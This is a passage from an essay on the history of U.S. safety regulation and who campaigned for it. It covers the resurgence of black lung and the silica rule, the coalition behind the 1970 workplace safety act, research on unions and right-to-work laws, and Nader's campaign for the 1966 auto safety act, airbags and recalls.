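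By the time the advantage appeared, though, few mines were unionized. The union share of active underground mines fell from 18.4 percent in 1993 to 8.9 percent in 2010, while the number of active mines fell from 949 to 433. The number of union mines therefore fell from about 175 to fewer than 40. Because union mines were larger, the union's share of miners was higher than its share of mines. Coal mining kept losing jobs after that, including more than 15,000 over the past decade.

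### The return of black lung

Accidents became rarer over this period, but black lung became more common again. In August 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards, published figures for miners in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia who had worked underground for at least 25 years. Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026) reports that 32.5 percent of them had the disease. The rate was last this high in 1978. It fell to its lowest point, 7 percent, in 1999 and had risen to 20.6 percent by 2018.

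The newest figure comes from X-rays of only 280 miners over five years, 91 of whom had the disease. With a sample that small, chance could shift the figure by about five or six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise since 1999. The sample also covers only working miners, so it misses many of the sickest. Clinics that treat retired and laid-off miners have seen the same trend. One group of clinics in southwestern Virginia diagnosed 2,400 new cases in five years.

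### Thinner seams, an old limit and a weaker union

Black lung rose as the union shrank, but the union's decline may not be the only cause, because the rock that miners cut also changed. Companies had mined out the thick coal seams of central Appalachia and turned to thin ones. The machines need as much height as before, so they cut more of the rock above and below the coal. That rock usually contains quartz, which is rich in silica, and silica dust is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust.

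The medical evidence supports this explanation. NIOSH researchers see signs of silica exposure on miners' X-rays, and they have found silica in lungs removed during transplants and autopsies. Douglas reported in *UMWA Demands Silica Dust Rules Be Implemented* that even the union's safety director, Josh Roberts, attributed the extra silica to thinner seams.

The National Mining Association, the industry's main trade group, attributes today's black lung cases to old exposures rather than current conditions, because the disease takes years to develop. That is partly right, since a miner who had 25 years underground when NIOSH tested the group must have started by about 2001. But Roberts said that miners in their mid-thirties now have progressive massive fibrosis, the most severe form, and they can hardly have started before about 2009. The association also points out that 97 percent of samples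 met the silica limit last year. Yet two news organizations analyzed federal data and found that miners had been over the limit more than 5,000 times since 2014, and the limit was twice what NIOSH had recommended.

NIOSH made that recommendation in 1974, and no administration of either party acted on it for 50 years. The union was much larger in the 1970s than it is now, so its later decline can't explain why the delay began. Perhaps silica seemed less urgent while the thick seams lasted. Miners also had no counterpart to ASME's boiler code committee, so they had to win each change from the government.

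The UMWA itself thinks union membership matters. In August 2026 it said the crisis was centered in nonunion mines, where it said miners who complain about dust usually risk their jobs. The 1969 act forbids employers to punish such complaints, so the union is arguing that this protection means little without someone to enforce it. The argument is plausible and fits Morantz's evidence that nonunion mines report fewer minor injuries, but the union has an obvious interest in making it.

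Morantz studied injuries, not lung disease, so her results don't show whether union decline contributed to the return of black lung. Union mines in her data also had seams about four inches thicker on average, so we would expect less rock dust there even if the union did nothing. A convincing test would compare dust samples at union and nonunion mines that cut similar seams with similar machines. For now, thinner seams and the old silica limit are the best explanation for the return of black lung. Union decline may have made it worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

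### The silica rule and its suspension

The union's weakness may matter more for what happened after the government acted. On April 18, 2024, under President Biden, MSHA issued a rule that halved the silica limit to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. It also required operators to take samples and correct any exposure above the limit. The plan had first appeared on the Labor Department's agenda in 1998. Coal mines had until April 14, 2025, to comply.

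They never had to. Industry groups sued, and on April 2, 2025, the National Stone, Sand & Gravel Association asked a federal appeals court to freeze the deadlines. Its members mine stone and gravel, which the rule also covered. Six days later MSHA, by then under President Trump, announced a four-month pause in enforcement, citing the restructuring of NIOSH and technical reasons. On April 11 the court froze the deadlines. MSHA did not object, according to Louisville Public Media's *Mining unions and lung doctors blocked from defending new safety rule* (2025).

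The UMWA and the United Steelworkers then asked to join the case and defend the rule themselves. Safety+Health's *Appeals court says unions can't intervene in lawsuit over MSHA silica rule* quotes their motion, in which they warned that the agency was "losing the stomach for the fight." A group of lung doctors made a similar request. Bloomberg Law's *Mine Safety Agency Rejects Union Intervention in Silica Suit* (2025) reports that MSHA opposed the unions, arguing that they had asked too late, faced no imminent harm, and had not shown that the agency was failing to represent the public. On April 30 the court turned the unions down without giving a reason.

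The agency's last argument was weak because it had already paused the rule it was supposed to be defending. In November 2025 the Labor Department told the court that it would reconsider the challenged parts of the rule. It did so in *The Secretary and SMI's Status Report* (2025), filed jointly with the Sorptive Minerals Institute, one of the industry groups that had sued it.

A bigger union might have lost the same motion, because courts don't consider a union's size when deciding who may join a case. Size matters more outside court. In 1969, 40,000 miners stopped work. In the fall of 2026, dozens of miners traveled to Washington to ask for a stronger silica rule, according to *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections* (Radmacher, 2026), a press release from the environmental group Appalachian Voices.

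Many of the people with the most reason to care about dust are sick or retired miners, who can testify and appeal to public sympathy but can no longer stop production by striking. Myers (2026) reported in *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes 'deregulatory' protections* that John Robinson, the vice president of the National Black Lung Association, learned he had black lung at 47 and is now 60.

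### The November 2026 proposal

MSHA proposed its replacement on November 10, 2026. The proposal keeps the limit of 50 micrograms, and the agency describes the changes as practical improvements that draw on the rules for other workplaces, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). The industry had accepted the lower limit but objected to how the government would enforce it, and the proposal changes enforcement more than anything else.

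*MSHA Silica Proposal* (Barab 2026), a critical reading by a writer on workplace safety, describes the main changes. The proposal would add a 21 percent margin of error, so a mine would break the rule only at about 60 micrograms. The 2024 rule let MSHA cite a company based on the company's own samples, but under the proposal only federal inspectors' samples would count. The proposal would also let operators rely more on respirators.

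A margin that always favors the operator lets a mine run steadily above the official limit, though some allowance for error is reasonable because samplers are not exact and an operator should not be penalized for a faulty reading. The change in evidence is probably more serious. Inspectors usually visit an underground coal mine four times a year, and dust levels vary from day to day as the machines move through coal and rock, so a mine could exceed the limit for weeks without an inspector measuring it. Radmacher adds that budget and staff cuts have left MSHA poorly placed to do all the sampling.

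Respirators are the oldest part of this dispute. Mining companies want to use them, as other industries do, when ventilation and water sprays don't reduce dust enough. Miners told reporters that masks clog, overheat, let fine particles through and make it hard to hear one another near heavy machines. Federal mining law also requires the air itself to be clean enough for a miner to work a whole career without getting black lung. A rule that relied on masks would shift some of the responsibility for prevention from the company to the miner.

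The public will have 60 days to comment on the proposal after it appears in the Federal Register, and MSHA will hold a hearing. Until a new rule takes effect or the court lifts its stay, inspectors will enforce the older silica limits, according to MSHA's *Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines* (2026).

Compensation for black lung has lasted better than the effort to prevent it. In 2024 more than 26,000 miners and surviving dependents drew $175 million from a federal trust fund. Coal companies pay into the fund, but bankruptcies have pushed some of the cost onto taxpayers, and the fund owes the Treasury more than $3 billion.

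## Workplace safety: the coalition behind the 1970 law

In 1970, a year after coal miners won their safety law, Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers most private employers, from steel mills to offices. Union lobbyists did the most to get the act passed, with help from environmental and consumer groups and from two presidents who wanted workers' votes. It is still in force, but employers and unions have fought over its enforcement since it passed.

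### The state factory acts

Massachusetts passed the country's first factory safety law in 1877. It required fire exits, ventilation, and guards on belts, shafts and gears. By 1897 fourteen states had similar laws, and organized labor had supplied most of the political pressure for them, according to the Department of Labor's history of the period. In Connecticut, opponents argued that inspections would cost the state money, expose trade secrets and weaken employers' voluntary efforts. They blocked a law until 1887, when the Knights of Labor, a national workers' organization, got one passed.

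Enforcement was poor. Ten years later Connecticut still had only one factory inspector, although it had money for assistants. Missouri told its larger towns to do their own inspections, but few tried. The Labor Department's historian, MacLaury (1981), noted in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that states with strict laws also tended to lose industry to states with lax ones.

Middle-class reformers had helped with the early laws, but they became much more prominent after 1900, when national magazines gave them a large audience. In 1907 the journalist William Hard estimated that one Chicago steel mill killed or seriously injured 1,200 of its 10,000 workers every year. A 1910 study described how white phosphorus destroyed the jaws of workers who made matches, and two years later Congress taxed matches containing it out of existence.

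Some large manufacturers may also have wanted safety laws. Suppose a law requires a ventilation system that costs $2,000 in any factory. A factory with 500 workers pays $4 per worker, while a rival with 20 workers pays $100. In *The Irony of Reform*, the economic historian Price Fishback (2006) found that states with larger factories adopted safety laws earlier, and that manufacturers sometimes shaped the laws to their own benefit.

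The statistics can't show how often large firms were behind the laws. Reformers thought big, mechanized factories were the most dangerous, so they would have pushed hardest in the states that had more of them. The states that passed laws early also had more factory workers and more union branches, and Fishback had to separate their effects from that of factory size. Large employers also didn't always favor regulation. In coal mining, they limited the laws and weakened their enforcement.

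### Union staff find allies

By the 1960s most union leaders had little interest in federal safety law. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, cared more about trade and labor law, and it made safety its first priority only in 1970, when a bill was already certain to pass. In *Liberalism at Work* (1986), the political scientist Charles Noble credits three union employees with changing this. George Taylor, an AFL-CIO economist, worked with public health officials. Anthony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers publicized hazards among union members and contacted environmentalists. John Sheehan of the Steelworkers lobbied Congress.

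Unions already paid the campaign's staff, so nobody had to raise money from the millions of workers who would benefit, and this got the campaign around Olson's collective action problem. But the unions still had to let their staff work on safety, and the Steelworkers did so partly for internal reasons. In 1968 a little-known staff lawyer won more than 40 percent of the vote against the union's president, I. W. Abel. Abel needed to win back the members, and he made safety one of his causes. He sent busloads of workers to Washington and committed the AFL-CIO's industrial unions to the campaign.

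President Johnson supported safety rules because he wanted new causes for his 1968 reelection campaign and because the rules would cost the federal government little, since employers would pay for most of the improvements. The Labor Department and the health department spent a year fighting over who would run the program, so Johnson's budget office designed it instead. Congress received the bill in January 1968 but never voted on it. The Labor Department may have hurt the bill's chances by publishing a booklet of gruesome accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 to 30 years old.

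That year more than a hundred labor, consumer, religious and environmental groups formed a coalition to lobby for the bill. The unions needed allies because many legislators disliked anything that looked like a favor to organized labor. A group of scientists signed a letter describing the factory as a concentrated version of the outside environment, and Ralph Nader's investigators exposed lax enforcement by federal agencies. Noble warned against exaggerating the allies' role, since workplace safety never became a main demand of either movement. Their support mattered most during the final votes, when it helped win over wavering members of Congress.

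### How the bill passed

President Nixon also wanted blue-collar votes, and in August 1969 he proposed his own bill. It gave the power to set standards to an independent board of experts instead of the Labor Department. Most safety professionals sympathized with employers, so the board would probably have been easier on business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had led the fight against Johnson's bill, endorsed Nixon's.

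The administration then tried to split the coalition. It worked out a compromise with AFL-CIO officials, who recommended it because they expected the House to reject anything stronger. The administration also offered Nader strong rights for workers to take part in enforcement, and he was willing to accept the board in return. The Steelworkers turned down both deals.

The coalition came close to losing. The Senate fell two votes short of adopting Nixon's plan, and the House easily passed the administration's version. But liberal committee chairmen chose the members who would reconcile the two bills, and those members adopted the Senate bill almost unchanged. Nixon signed it on December 29, 1970. MacLaury wrote that labor had resisted any compromise, while Noble wrote that the Steelworkers refused to settle when the federation was ready to. If Noble's more detailed account is right, the act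 owes much of its strength to that refusal.

The act lets the Labor Department set standards, inspect workplaces without warning and fine employers. It also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, even where no specific standard applies. Workers can request an inspection, accompany the inspector and see the findings. The act created NIOSH, the research agency that later tracked the return of black lung.

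The unions made four concessions at the end:

- They gave up guaranteed pay for workers who walked off a hazardous job.
- The secretary of labor could not close a plant on his own authority.
- Employers could appeal to a separate commission.
- Where there was no union, the department did not have to hold an election to choose a worker to accompany the inspector.

The last of these left many nonunion workers with a legal right but nobody to exercise it for them, though it may have seemed minor.

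### Did the law depend on unions?

Noble thought this was the act's central weakness. Someone had to help workers use their rights and press the department for new standards. Unions could do both, but they represented only a minority of private workers, and many unions cared little about safety. The act did not require employers to set up safety committees or give existing ones any power. Noble judged that by the mid-1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, had issued few major standards and made little measurable difference to working conditions.

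Noble discussed other explanations for this record. Some critics thought the act promised more protection than firms facing foreign competition could afford. Others blamed detailed rules written by distant officials who knew little about production. Still others blamed political opposition, especially from the Reagan administration. Noble agreed that the opposition had done damage, but he thought this did not explain why it had succeeded when the public supported the law. He argued that it succeeded because the act left employers in control of the workplace and gave workers no real part in running it.

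However, unions put much more effort into safety after 1970. According to Noble's own evidence, only a few had active safety departments before the act, but about 50 had continuing programs by the early 1980s. A group of unions in high-hazard industries doubled their professional safety staff between 1976 and 1983. If OSHA still produced few standards, political opposition seems to explain more of this than Noble allowed.

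His preferred design might also have depended on unions. *What Unions Do for Regulation* (Morantz, 2017) reviewed research on joint safety committees, which many other countries use. Studies in Britain, Ontario and New Jersey found that these committees achieved little without union support. Sweden has had more success in small firms with few union members, which regional safety representatives can inspect. But national unions arrange the hiring of these representatives, who can enter only workplaces with at least one union member. Noble was probably right that the act relies on unions, but a design that would have relied on them much less is hard to find.

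### What unions do to inspections

If Noble is right, a union should change how the government enforces the law. An early study by David Weil compared union and nonunion factories in 1985 and found that inspectors visited the union ones more often and penalized them more heavily. But dangerous factories may attract both unions and inspectors, which would produce the same pattern even if unions had no effect.

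Sojourner and Yang (2020), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, used a better comparison. American workers usually form a union by voting on it, and a workplace where the union wins 52 percent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 48 percent. Only the first gets a union, so if the two later differ, the union is the likely reason. They applied this comparison to elections at about 31,000 workplaces between 1985 and 2009.

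After narrow union wins, there were about 7 more inspections per 1,000 workplaces a year, compared with an average of 30. All of the increase came from inspections that followed complaints, not from those OSHA scheduled itself. Union representatives were also about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany inspectors. Inspectors were no more likely to find a violation on a given visit, but when they did, they cited more violations or more serious ones.

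In the study, the number of elections changed abruptly at the 50 percent line, which suggests that unions or employers sometimes manipulated very close outcomes. But Sojourner and Yang got similar results when they adjusted for each workplace's earlier record and when they left out the closest elections, so the evidence that unions increase enforcement is fairly strong. The study also shows a limit to Noble's argument, because scheduled inspections reached union and nonunion workplaces alike.

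More enforcement does not necessarily reduce injuries. Sojourner and Yang's study of close union elections found no clear effect on injuries, but OSHA's records included only a quarter to a third of workplace deaths. Another study of close elections had better accident data and also found no effect. Morantz's review, however, found that studies of deaths and severe injuries usually showed union workplaces were safer, while studies of all injuries often did not. Her own work on coal found much the same pattern. Michaels, who led OSHA under President Obama, and his colleagues (2023) found that unions also make employers more likely to report injuries as the law requires.

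Counts of violations are even harder to interpret, because they depend on both the hazards and how closely someone looks for them. Inspectors found 34 percent fewer violations per visit at union construction sites in 2019, according to Safety+Health, but Weil had found more violations at union factories. Both results could be right if unions prevented more hazards in construction and mainly exposed them in manufacturing.

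### The dispute over right-to-work laws

Right-to-work laws forbid contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. These laws tend to reduce union membership, so researchers can use them to test how weaker unions affect safety. In *Does 'right to work' imperil the right to health?*, Michael Zoorob (2018) compared workplace death rates within each state across the years 1992 to 2016, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell by one percentage point, the death rate rose by about 2.8 percent.

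Another factor could have both reduced union membership and made work more dangerous, so Zoorob looked only at the declines that followed right-to-work laws. These laws cut union density by 2.855 percentage points on average, and each lost point raised the death rate by 4.963 percent. Multiplying the two gives his main estimate, that the laws raised workplace deaths by 14.2 percent.

This method works only if right-to-work laws affect workplace deaths solely through their effect on unions. A legislature that passes such a law may also weaken other protections for workers in the same years, and Zoorob could adjust for that only roughly. Only five states adopted these laws in the period he studied, and the margin of error around his estimate runs from about 2 to 26 percent.

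Zang, Hu and Wang (2024) tried to solve this problem in *Revisiting the Occupational Health Impact of the Right-to-Work Laws*. They used 23 states that never passed a right-to-work law to predict how many deaths six states with such laws would have had without them, then compared the prediction with what happened. Unlike Zoorob's method, theirs lets the effect differ between states and grow over time. It also allows for some hidden trends, such as a national shift toward conservative policies that affects some states more than others.

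They found with the older method that the laws raised deaths by 15 percent, close to Zoorob's figure. The new method gave a similar but much less certain estimate, so they could not rule out that the laws had no effect and reported a "null" result.

David Bartram (2025), in *Evaluating the workplace fatalities impact of "right-to-work" laws*, disagreed with this conclusion. He argued that tests of statistical significance assume a random sample, and that these data are not a random sample. He thought researchers should look at the size of the estimate, which suggested a larger increase in deaths than Zoorob's.

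Bartram is right that failing to rule out zero is very different from showing that the effect is zero, and the laws may have raised deaths substantially. But six states are too few to be confident that they did. Even with complete data, we would have to guess how many people would have died in those states without the laws, and that guess could be far off.

### The law after half a century

The act has passed the first test of durability, since it is still law in late 2026 even though union density fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 10.3 percent in 2019. Public support has helped. In a 1981 poll, at the height of Reagan's campaign against regulation, two-thirds of Americans opposed sharp cuts in OSHA's enforcement. Some employers may have helped as well. Fishback cites a 1985 study by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who argued that OSHA survived because large and unionized firms lobbied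 for it. These firms would be Yandle's bootleggers, who profit when a rule costs their rivals more.

Enforcement is much weaker. In the early 2020s federal and state agencies had about 1,850 inspectors, or one for every 70,000 workers. Sojourner and Yang report 83,380 inspections in 2014, when there were 9.1 million private workplaces. At that rate, inspectors would need 109 years to visit each workplace once. MSHA, the separate agency for mines, must inspect every underground coal mine four times a year. OSHA concentrates on dangerous workplaces, so it inspects those more often than the average suggests, but most employers can expect never to see an inspector unless someone complains. Complaints are therefore important, and unions make them more likely.

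Updating safety rules has been even harder. In 1911 Wisconsin created a commission that could write safety rules itself, so that reformers would not have to return to the legislature for every new hazard. Eighteen states had such commissions by 1930, though only six made much use of this power. The 1970 act gave the Labor Department similar authority nationwide.

But Congress can still cancel OSHA's rules. In November 2000 OSHA issued an ergonomics rule to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repeated motion. Business groups opposed it, and Congress repealed it in March 2001 under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law lets Congress cancel a new rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one unless Congress authorizes it. Unions had campaigned for the ergonomics rule for years but could not save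 it. OSHA has had no general ergonomics standard since.

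## Cars: consumer advocates and the 1966 safety law

Miners and steelworkers already had unions when they asked Congress for safety laws, but drivers had only automobile clubs, which they joined for maps and towing and which didn't lead the campaign for safer cars. Yet in 1966 Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which put the auto industry under federal safety regulation for the first time. A few physicians, crash researchers, officials and senators pushed for it, along with Ralph Nader, a young lawyer with no organization and hardly any money.

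### The second collision

Cars killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965. For decades, safety campaigns had focused on roads and drivers. The auto industry supported this approach and believed that safety features did not sell, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a Federal Highway Administration history.

Crash researchers asked instead what injured people in a crash. The car hits something and stops, and a moment later the people inside hit the steering column or the dashboard, or are thrown out of a door. A better-designed car can soften this second collision even when the driver has made a mistake. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash while training as a pilot, studied people who lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He later started a program at Cornell that collected reports on car crashes. John Paul Stapp, an Air Force physician, rode rocket sleds to learn how much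 sudden braking a body could survive. William Haddon, a public health physician, argued for studying crashes the way doctors study disease.

Their work reached Washington partly through Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had called crashes an epidemic in a 1959 article. In 1964 he hired Nader as a part-time consultant for $50 a day. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused manufacturers of putting style before safety, and said the industry financed safety groups that blamed drivers because this was cheaper than building safer cars. The book's best-known chapter attacked the early Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear end could swing out of control.

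The Corvair was probably not Nader's best example. A 1972 federal study concluded that the 1960–63 models were no more likely to lose control than comparable cars. But his argument about the second collision did not depend on the Corvair and was supported by years of crash research.

### General Motors and the Senate

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, before the book appeared. Over the next year his subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses, with Nader as an unpaid consultant, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). President Johnson sent Congress a bill in March 1966. According to the University of Delaware Library's account of the act, the bill would have allowed the government to set safety standards but not required it to, and Ribicoff wanted mandatory standards with deadlines.

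General Motors (GM) then helped its opponents by having Nader investigated. The company already faced more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair, and it had a law firm hire a private detective, Vincent Gillen. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* put the cost of the investigation at $6,700. Gillen's agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives. GM said it only wanted to know whether Nader was working for people suing the company, but Gillen had also told his agents to look into Nader's politics, drinking and sex life.

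In February 1966 two of the detectives followed Nader into a Senate office building, where guards told them to leave. The subcommittee's staff director told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On March 22 GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller.

The Senate passed its bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House approved the final version 365 to 0 in August. The act required the government to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967, and banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them. Officials could inspect factories, and manufacturers had to notify owners of safety defects. The early standards covered equipment such as seat belts, door latches and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Johnson appointed Haddon to run the new agency.

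### What took the place of members

A car safety law of some kind was likely even without the scandal. Ribicoff had been holding hearings for almost a year, and Johnson sent his bill to Congress a week before GM admitted to the investigation. The scandal probably made the law stronger, because afterwards few members of Congress wanted to be seen helping GM weaken it. The trade paper Automotive News reported that the law was much tougher than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

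Nader's campaign was James Q. Wilson's standard example of policy entrepreneurship. Nader brought detailed knowledge of the industry and a willingness to work for almost nothing. Ribicoff had the power to call witnesses, reporters gave the campaign an audience of millions, and GM served as its villain. Legislators could offer nearly every voter a safer car and leave the cost to the manufacturers.

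Much of this was luck. Nader had no members to mobilize and no way to stop a factory, so he would have had little leverage if GM had ignored the book. The campaign also needed a public that already cared about road safety, and it had one because 49,000 people a year were dying on the roads.

### Turning fame into an organization

Nader sued GM for invading his privacy, and in 1970 the company settled for $425,000. He promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring GM.

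He also used his fame to recruit students, and from 1968 he sent teams of them to investigate federal agencies for very little pay. The press called them Nader's Raiders. In 1970 he and Consumers Union founded the Center for Auto Safety. Consumers Union had largely solved Olson's problem by selling a magazine, *Consumer Reports*, which people bought for help choosing a refrigerator or a car. In 1971 Nader founded Public Citizen, which raised money from small donors by mail and set up a group of lawyers the next year to bring lawsuits.

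Donors could not vote on what these groups did, and most only sent a check. This made the groups cheap to run and quick to act, but a legislator who defied them did not face an angry local chapter, as he might if he defied a union. The groups depended on publicity and on judges and officials who would listen. In 1977 Joan Claybrook, a former Nader lobbyist, became head of the car safety agency. Within months Nader publicly demanded her resignation because he thought the government was giving automakers too long to install airbags.

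### The consumer agency that Congress rejected

The movement's main goal in the 1970s was a federal agency to represent consumers. Its lawyers would have argued for consumers before other agencies and in court, where companies had lawyers and the public usually did not. The agency would not have written rules, but it would have given consumers a permanent, paid advocate that did not depend on Nader or donations. The House voted on versions of the proposal four times.

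| Year | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 344 | 44 |
| 1974 | 293 | 94 |
| 1975 | 208 | 199 |
| 1978 | 189 | 227 |

The Senate had blocked the early bills, and President Ford threatened to veto the 1975 version. By February 1978 President Carter supported the agency, so the House vote decided the matter.

Support for the agency fell even though Democrats, who were more sympathetic to it, gained 49 House seats in the 1974 election, so turnover in Congress can't be the main reason. Business had organized against the bill. The chief executives of large companies formed the Business Roundtable in 1972, and it joined the Chamber of Commerce and small business groups in campaigning against it. The number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to almost 2,500 in 1982. Large firms could organize easily, as Olson predicted, but they had seen little need to until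 the safety, environmental and consumer laws of 1966 to 1972.

Lobbying was only one reason the proposed agency was defeated. Many voters had lost trust in government and disliked the idea of another agency. Nader's side asked supporters to mail nickels to members of Congress, because the agency would have cost each American about five cents a year. But the small sum also showed how little most people had at stake. Nader's personal attacks on wavering members probably lost votes too.

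After 1978 the consumer movement won fewer new laws and spent more of its effort defending old ones. Congress did not create another major consumer agency until 2010, after a financial crisis. After Nader ran for president in 2000, many Democrats blamed him for their defeat, and some stopped giving to groups he had founded. Nader's old groups still sue and lobby, but national campaigns for new safety rules often start elsewhere, as with the parents campaigning for rules on chatbots.

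### The airbag rule

In the early 1970s, most Americans did not wear seat belts. The car safety agency, by then called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore decided to require passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. Automakers could install either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically.

Automakers resisted the safety rules. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes a secretly taped meeting in which Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, told President Nixon that shoulder harnesses and headrests were "complete wastes of money." Iacocca preferred the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the front-seat occupants buckled up. Mashaw and Harfst's legal history of NHTSA, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), reports that the agency accepted the interlock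 as an alternative after Ford officials met with Nixon.

In 1972 a federal court struck down most of the passive restraint rule because NHTSA's crash test was flawed, but it left the interlock in place. Automakers put it in their 1974 models. The public had wanted safer cars in 1966, but drivers hated being forced to buckle up. Although safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, Congress banned them in 1974, along with any seat belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

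President Ford's transportation secretary suspended plans to require passive restraints (airbags or automatic belts), and Carter's revived them. In October 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA repealed the requirement before it had taken effect. The agency had expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in 99 percent of them. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, so NHTSA argued that the rule might save few lives.

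State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, and an insurance trade association sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them. All nine justices agreed that if automatic belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags instead of dropping the whole rule. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. Justice White wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost." The Court ordered the government to give better reasons for its decision but did not order it to require airbags.

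Car insurers had much the same motive as the boiler insurers a century earlier, and they could afford years of litigation. Nader had accused them in 1965 of keeping quiet about designs they knew were unsafe, but since then Haddon, one of the physicians who started the campaign, had left the government to run the insurers' highway safety institute. The insurers' role is the best evidence in the car case for Yandle's view that a rule lasts longer when somebody profits from it.

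In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 models. She promised to cancel it if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Automakers financed a lobbying campaign for belt laws, and many states passed them, but too few met her conditions. The rule stayed in force, and Iacocca, by then the head of Chrysler, began to advertise airbags. In 1991 Congress required airbags in both front seats, starting with all cars from the 1998 model year.

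The belt laws probably saved more lives than the airbags did. Fewer than 15 percent of Americans wore seat belts in 1983, and more than 80 percent did by 2007. NHTSA estimated that belts saved 14,570 people in 2002 and airbags 2,473, though many older cars still had no airbags. Some states would surely have passed belt laws anyway, as other countries had, but Dole's offer gave automakers a strong reason to lobby for them. Early airbags also killed nearly 300 people, many of them small children, in crashes they would probably have survived otherwise.

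### How many lives did the standards save?

The best estimate comes from NHTSA's own researchers. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) calculated in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. They attributed 552,174 of these to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

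The researchers start with evaluations of each technology, which typically compare crashes of vehicles built shortly before and after manufacturers added it. Suppose a technology prevents 20 percent of deaths in a certain kind of crash, and 80 people die in such crashes in cars that have it. Without it, 100 would have died, so it saved 20 lives. The researchers add up these estimates for every technology and year.

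The hardest part is estimating what manufacturers would have done without a rule. Mashaw and Harfst pointed out that all 18 car technologies in an earlier NHTSA study were on sale before the government required them, and that 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Voluntary measures accounted for only 14 percent of the lives saved in that study, compared with 36 percent in the 2024 study. The newer split is more believable, but it could still be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers might have extended a popular feature to every car without a rule, or they might have introduced it only because they expected one.

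Drivers may also take more risks in safer cars, which would cancel some of the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that this had wiped out the gains from the early standards, but later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, a press release about the new research, overstates the findings by crediting all 860,000 lives saved to the standards. The Center for Auto Safety has claimed that 3.5 million lives were saved from 1966 to 2014. Reaching roughly that number requires assuming that the death rate per mile would never have fallen without the law, which is implausible because roads, medical care and drivers' habits also improved. Even if the true number is half of NHTSA's 552,174, the act saved more than a quarter of a million people.

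An estimated 36,640 people still died on American roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). But Americans drive far more than they did in 1965, and the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven was the second-lowest on record.

### From standards to recalls

Congress expected NHTSA to work mainly by setting standards that would force manufacturers to develop safer technology. It gave the agency power to deal with defective cars almost as an afterthought. Mashaw and Harfst found that by the mid-1980s the agency had largely reversed these priorities. It oversaw the recall of about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980, while no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

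Courts made it hard for NHTSA to issue standards. From 1968 to 1978 they decided ten lawsuits over the agency's rules, and the agency lost six. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked in real traffic, but this evidence often didn't exist because companies could sue before anyone had to install the technology. The same courts were more lenient in recall cases, where the agency only had to show that a safety part had failed in more than a handful of cars. In 1974 Congress strengthened recalls by requiring free repairs.

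In their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst blamed this legal environment rather than pressure from industry. The two are not clearly separate, because companies or their trade associations brought all six lawsuits that NHTSA lost. One auto executive reportedly said that fighting even minor rules kept regulators from getting to the major ones.

The shift matters because recalls do much less for safety than good standards can. A recall fixes a part that has failed, but a 2008 federal study attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle. A standard can protect people in the other crashes too. Still, one statistical study found that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent.

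Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA's retreat from standards was largely a myth. He agreed that the agency had issued fewer rules, an average of 19 a year from 1977 to 1986 compared with 49 in the previous decade. But he said it had kept issuing a substantial number, and that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court. Mashaw and Harfst replied that the number of rules is a poor measure of what they achieve. Seven standards, all dating from the early 1970s or earlier, accounted for 97.5 percent of the lives NHTSA credited its rules with saving in 2002. Mashaw and Harfst have the stronger argument, though the comparison favors old standards because more cars on the road comply with them.

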